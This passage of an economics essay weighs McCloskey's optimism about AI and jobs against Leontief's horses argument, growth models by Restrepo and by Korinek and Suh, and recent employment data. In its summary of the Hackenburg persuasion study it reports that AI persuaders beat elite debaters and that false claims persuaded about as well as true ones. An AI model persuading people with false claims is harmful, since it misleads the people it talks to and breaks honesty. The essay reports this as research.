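The definition is demanding, because a tool can raise output and still make a skill less valuable. Satellite navigation lets a new taxi driver find any street, but it lowers the value of the knowledge that an experienced London driver has spent years memorising. McCloskey overlooks this effect when she claims that better tools raise wages. The example is also a problem for Acemoglu and his colleagues, because satellite navigation helps new drivers and hurts experienced ones, so a government that wanted pro-worker technology would have to decide which workers to help.

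Businesses already have a reason to build tools that make their staff more productive, so anyone arguing for steering has to explain why they would build too few. One explanation is that a firm doesn't count what its workers lose. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and could earn only $40,000 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same job for $48,000 a year. The firm saves $2,000 a year by buying the machine, but the worker loses $10,000, so the country is $8,000 a year worse off.

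McCloskey could answer that the wage is the problem. If a union had pushed it up by $10,000, as she says of the car industry, then without the union the firm would have had no reason to buy the machine. That reply is sound where a union is responsible, but pay can exceed what a worker could earn elsewhere for other reasons, such as long experience with one employer. The firm may then automate too much even without a union.

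In a review of Maximilian Kasy's *The Means of Prediction*, Autor (2026) calls it "almost self-evidently correct" that the main conflicts over AI are among people with divergent interests, not between people and machines. This strengthens the case for steering AI, because it implies that somebody already chooses its direction. The executives and investors who decide what to build have their own interests, which may differ from those of employees.

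### Disagreements about facts and about values

The two sides disagree about whether competing firms automate too much and whether governments could do better. Evidence could settle much of this disagreement. In her 2024 essay, McCloskey asks people to test state policies "by serious calculations of cost and benefit, and then by actual outcomes". This is a fair standard, but she does not apply it to AI subsidies in her review.

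One of her examples in that essay supports her argument poorly. She says that drivers began wearing seat belts mainly out of prudence, while the state imposed expensive air bags that save fewer lives. But most American drivers didn't wear seat belts until states began requiring it in the 1980s. Her point about what officials can know is stronger. It applies most clearly to subsidies, because someone must identify the technologies that deserve them. It applies less to antitrust, which doesn't require anyone to predict which skills will be valuable.

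McCloskey's values differ most from Acemoglu and Johnson's over power. She uses "coercion" only for physical force, so in her view an employer does not coerce a worker who is free to leave, even if the next job pays much less. In Boise she said she wished people were less frightened of Amazon and more frightened of ICE, the American immigration police. Acemoglu and Johnson worry more about private power, including employers who monitor their staff and firms that decide which machines everyone else will work with. McCloskey also says Acemoglu and his co-authors confuse liberty, which is not being forced, with wealth, which is being able to afford things. Because of these differences, two people could agree that a subsidy would raise wages by 2 percent and still disagree about whether that justified the taxes.

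McCloskey also gives less weight than Acemoglu and Johnson to the people who live through a transition. She considers a generation of poor wages small compared with a 3,000 percent rise in income, while they treat it as a harm that better choices could have reduced. Her comparison is a decisive argument against steering technology only if steering would put long-run growth at risk. She thinks it would, and writes that state direction "can kill" the enrichment, "as it regularly has". If a modest programme of support for pro-worker tools left growth intact, nobody would have to choose between today's workers and later generations.

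## The objection that AI differs in kind

McCloskey's forecast for displaced workers assumes that machines leave other work worth paying people to do, as the power loom and the dial telephone did. A capable enough AI system might do the loom minder's job, the secretary's job and whatever job came next. Under full substitution, machines can do every paid task that people can, at lower cost. New kinds of work would still appear, but employers would give them to machines from the start.

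Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why new tasks might not protect workers from automation. They point out that a new job usually recombines small, old operations. Prompt engineering, for example, means deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things before AI existed. If machines can do each small operation, they can probably do any job that combines those operations.

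### Leontief's horses

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief gave the objection its best-known form in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). He argued that engines had replaced muscle but made workers' minds more valuable, because somebody had to control the engines. Computers were now replacing mental work as well. He thought that claiming a displaced worker will always find a job in another industry was as wrong as claiming that horses could have found one after the tractor arrived.

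The history of the American horse population shows that a good record can mislead. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that it grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million horses and mules, even though railways had replaced the stagecoach. By 1960, after the arrival of the car and the tractor, only three million remained. Someone who applied McCloskey's reasoning in 1900, after sixty years of successful adjustment, would have expected horses to stay in demand.

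Leontief also considered whether workers could keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. He compared this to a farmer feeding his horses fewer oats. The farmer could have kept the horses a little longer, but tractors kept improving and horses need some food to survive.

More than forty years later there is still no mass unemployment, so McCloskey could add Leontief to her list of failed pessimists, although he gave no date for his prediction. He also wrote that computers could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions, a category that leaves out much of the work AI systems now do. He thought creative imagination was the one irreplaceable faculty, and he expected only a few outstanding people to earn a living from it.

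Brynjolfsson and McAfee object that Leontief missed important differences between people and horses, since people can own capital, vote and revolt. But Leontief (1979) had already pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that people, unlike horses, can reason and vote. These differences could protect people's incomes without making their labour more valuable. Leontief wanted shorter working hours and public income support, and he agreed with McCloskey that governments should not hold back the machines.

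### Speed and full substitution

A weaker objection is that AI displaces workers faster than earlier machines did, or in more occupations at once. Displaced workers could still move to other work, but they would have less time to do so and would face more competition for it. McCloskey could accept this and keep her long-run forecast, which only the full-substitution version of the objection contradicts.

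AI is improving unusually fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. AT&T, by comparison, took nearly a century to replace its telephone operators. However, the index measures what machines can do, and employers may take much longer to reorganise around them. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely, so even a perfect score would not amount to machines replacing all human work.

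Radiology shows that AI can become able to do a task without eliminating the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recounts that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply, partly because the population is ageing. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent, talk to other doctors and sign the report. This is good evidence against counting every task exposed to AI as a lost job. It does not answer Leontief, because full substitution would include the rest of the radiologist's work.

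### The ceiling on wages

Comparative advantage could keep people employed even under full substitution. Computing power is limited, and a machine that is busy with one task cannot do another at the same moment. But no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work:

highest possible wage = cost of a machine-hour ÷ human hours it replaces

If an hour of machine time costs $8 and replaces two hours of human work, nobody will pay a person more than $4 an hour for that work. If the machine time falls to $1 an hour, the maximum wage falls to 50 cents. People could still find jobs at that wage, but few could live on it, and a legal minimum wage above it would leave them unemployed.

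Cheaper goods would partly offset a fall in wages. Suppose a worker used to earn $20 an hour and spent half of it on rent and half on goods that machines now make for a tenth of the old price. What he used to buy with an hour's pay now costs $11, so if his wage fell to $4, an hour's pay would buy about 36 percent of it. If rent also fell by nine-tenths, the same purchases would cost $2 and he would be twice as well off as before. McCloskey's argument that machines raise real wages by lowering prices could therefore hold even if machines fully substituted for workers, but only if housing, land and energy became cheap too.

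Scarce computing power would also help workers, because the price of a machine-hour depends on what else the machine could be doing. If a drug company will pay $60 for an hour of machine time, nobody will rent the machine out for $8 to do filing, and the ceiling on a filing clerk's wage is $30. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, the world's computers have the capacity of between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Software may need far less computation than a brain for the same job, but for now the shortage gives workers some protection.

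### Two models of the long run

Restrepo asks what happens as that shortage ends. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work through machines, if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality. Continued growth requires more and more bottleneck work but not more supplementary work.

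In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If people alone did some essential task, their output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and they would hold back the whole economy. It would then be worth using machines for that task too, even though comparative advantage seems to suggest that people and machines should specialise. Restrepo compares this to trade between a very large country and a small one, where the large country makes both goods and its costs set both prices.

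If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up as a simple sum:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

Here A is the output from one unit of computing power. Each worker earns the value of the computing power their work saves. Suppose replacing all workers would take 100 units. When the economy has 100 units of computing power, workers receive half of all income. When it has 9,900, they receive 1 percent, although their wages are the same if A is unchanged. Labour's share falls towards zero because income from computing power grows.

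Restrepo also finds that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. He reasons that a group of workers could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they always had, so competition would keep workers as a whole from earning less than that. Particular groups could still lose badly. The argument fails if workers need some other scarce resource, such as land, because workers in the zone would have to bid for it against the AI economy. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

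Korinek and Suh are gloomier about wages. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over harder and harder tasks. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. New investment can restore wages if it keeps up with automation. They simulate four cases.

| Case | What machines take over | Wages |
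|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail of hard ones left | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

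Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output, which falls by almost two-thirds, to 0.5, in the collapse. In the baseline AGI case, the economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year.

The two models differ mainly because Korinek and Suh assume that workers need capital, such as buildings and equipment. Once capital can do almost any task by itself, its return roughly triples, so workers who withdrew to an AI-free zone could no longer afford the equipment they once used. This assumption seems more realistic than Restrepo's, in which workers in the zone need only their own skills. But Korinek and Suh also treat society as a single household that owns all the capital, so the household gets richer even as its wages collapse. In a real country, the result would depend on who owned the capital.

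Their results also depend heavily on the assumptions. If AI speeds up research enough, wages eventually rise again, because better technology makes everyone more productive. If some natural resource is fixed and earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case. A government could also keep wages growing in the baseline AGI case by slowing automation from year 14. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced. McCloskey would recognise that as the stagnation she warns about.

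### Work that may stay human

Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject the argument, often made by optimists, that there will always be work because human wants are endless. They point out that demand for transport has grown enormously without helping horses. They put more weight on wants that only other people can satisfy. Audiences go to plays and sports matches to see human ability, and regulars go to a bar partly for the company.

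Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep human "nostalgic jobs", and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. They doubt that all these jobs would last, since human judges would be hard to defend if AI judges were plainly fairer. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best medical care because it lacked "the human touch".

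A lot depends on how much extra people will pay for a human. If customers will pay $10 more for an hour of a human waiter than for an hour of a machine, the $4 ceiling becomes $14. If they refuse a machine at any price, there is no ceiling. Some people surely feel that way about priests and actors, but few do about whoever processes their insurance claim, and far more people work in offices than as actors.

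Other economists question whether machines will ever do everything more cheaply than people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) observes that movement and handling objects, which people find easy, can take a machine enormous amounts of computation. If automating essential physical tasks stays expensive enough, people keep doing them and keep a share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to set goals, check machines' work and accept legal liability for it. Both replies are plausible for some years at least. The argument about checking is weaker as a forecast of employment, because one person may be able to take responsibility for the work of many machines.

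### Deciding and persuading

McCloskey expects the work that remains to consist more and more of deciding and persuading, and she estimates that persuasion, which she calls "sweet talk", already makes up a quarter of national income. In *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*, Antioch explains how McCloskey and the economist Arjo Klamer reached a similar figure in 1995. They guessed how much of each occupation's work is persuasion: all of a lawyer's, three-quarters of a teacher's, manager's or salesperson's, and half of a police officer's. They applied these weights to American employment in 1993 and got 26 percent. Antioch used much the same weights and got 30 percent for 2009. The rise fits McCloskey's prediction, but the weights are guesses, and managers and salespeople account for nearly two-thirds of the 1993 total.

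McCloskey assumed that people would do the persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether people are still better at it. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

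Coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and cut its messages from about 300 words to about 50. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

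These results make it hard to treat persuasion as something only people can do, at least in writing. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and small gifts, not employment. Their persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to, and none were experienced salespeople or negotiators. A manager who talks a reluctant team into a new plan relies on authority and years of acquaintance, which the experiments did not test. They also did not test decision-making, and a company may want a person to choose and take the blame even when a machine writes the better argument.

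### Employment since ChatGPT

The best evidence of job losses so far concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers up to June 2026, to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job displacement.

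The 19 percent is a relative figure. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that after November 2022, employment in this age group fell by 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and rose by 10 percent in the less exposed ones. The gap has widened since July 2025, when it was 15 percent. Employment has declined only in occupations where AI mainly automates work, and is flat or rising where AI mainly assists people.

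The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of the US government's monthly household survey by Chandar, one of the three economists behind the payroll study. He found no systematic difference in employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI. These findings and those of the payroll study can all be true, because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the labour force.

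Economists also disagree about how much of the young workers' loss is due to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that these jobs were already in decline when ChatGPT was released. According to *The Capability Transfer*, the European Central Bank and the OECD blame most of the weakness in youth employment on a cooling economy and a long-standing mismatch of skills. A slowdown alone would not easily explain why the losses are concentrated where AI automates work, so AI probably accounts for some of them.

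The national studies support McCloskey's view that new technology has not so far caused mass unemployment. The payroll study supports the weaker objection, that AI may disrupt work faster or more widely than she allows. It is also awkward for her because young people adapted best to the dial telephone and the decline of farming, but this time they seem to be losing ground while experienced workers keep their jobs. The 10 percent growth in less exposed occupations suggests that some young people are finding other work, as she would expect, though it does not show whether they earn as much.

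None of these studies tests full substitution. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so a healthy labour market in 2026 fits their forecast as well as it fits McCloskey's. Falling pay for experienced workers across many occupations while output per person rose quickly would be better evidence for full substitution.
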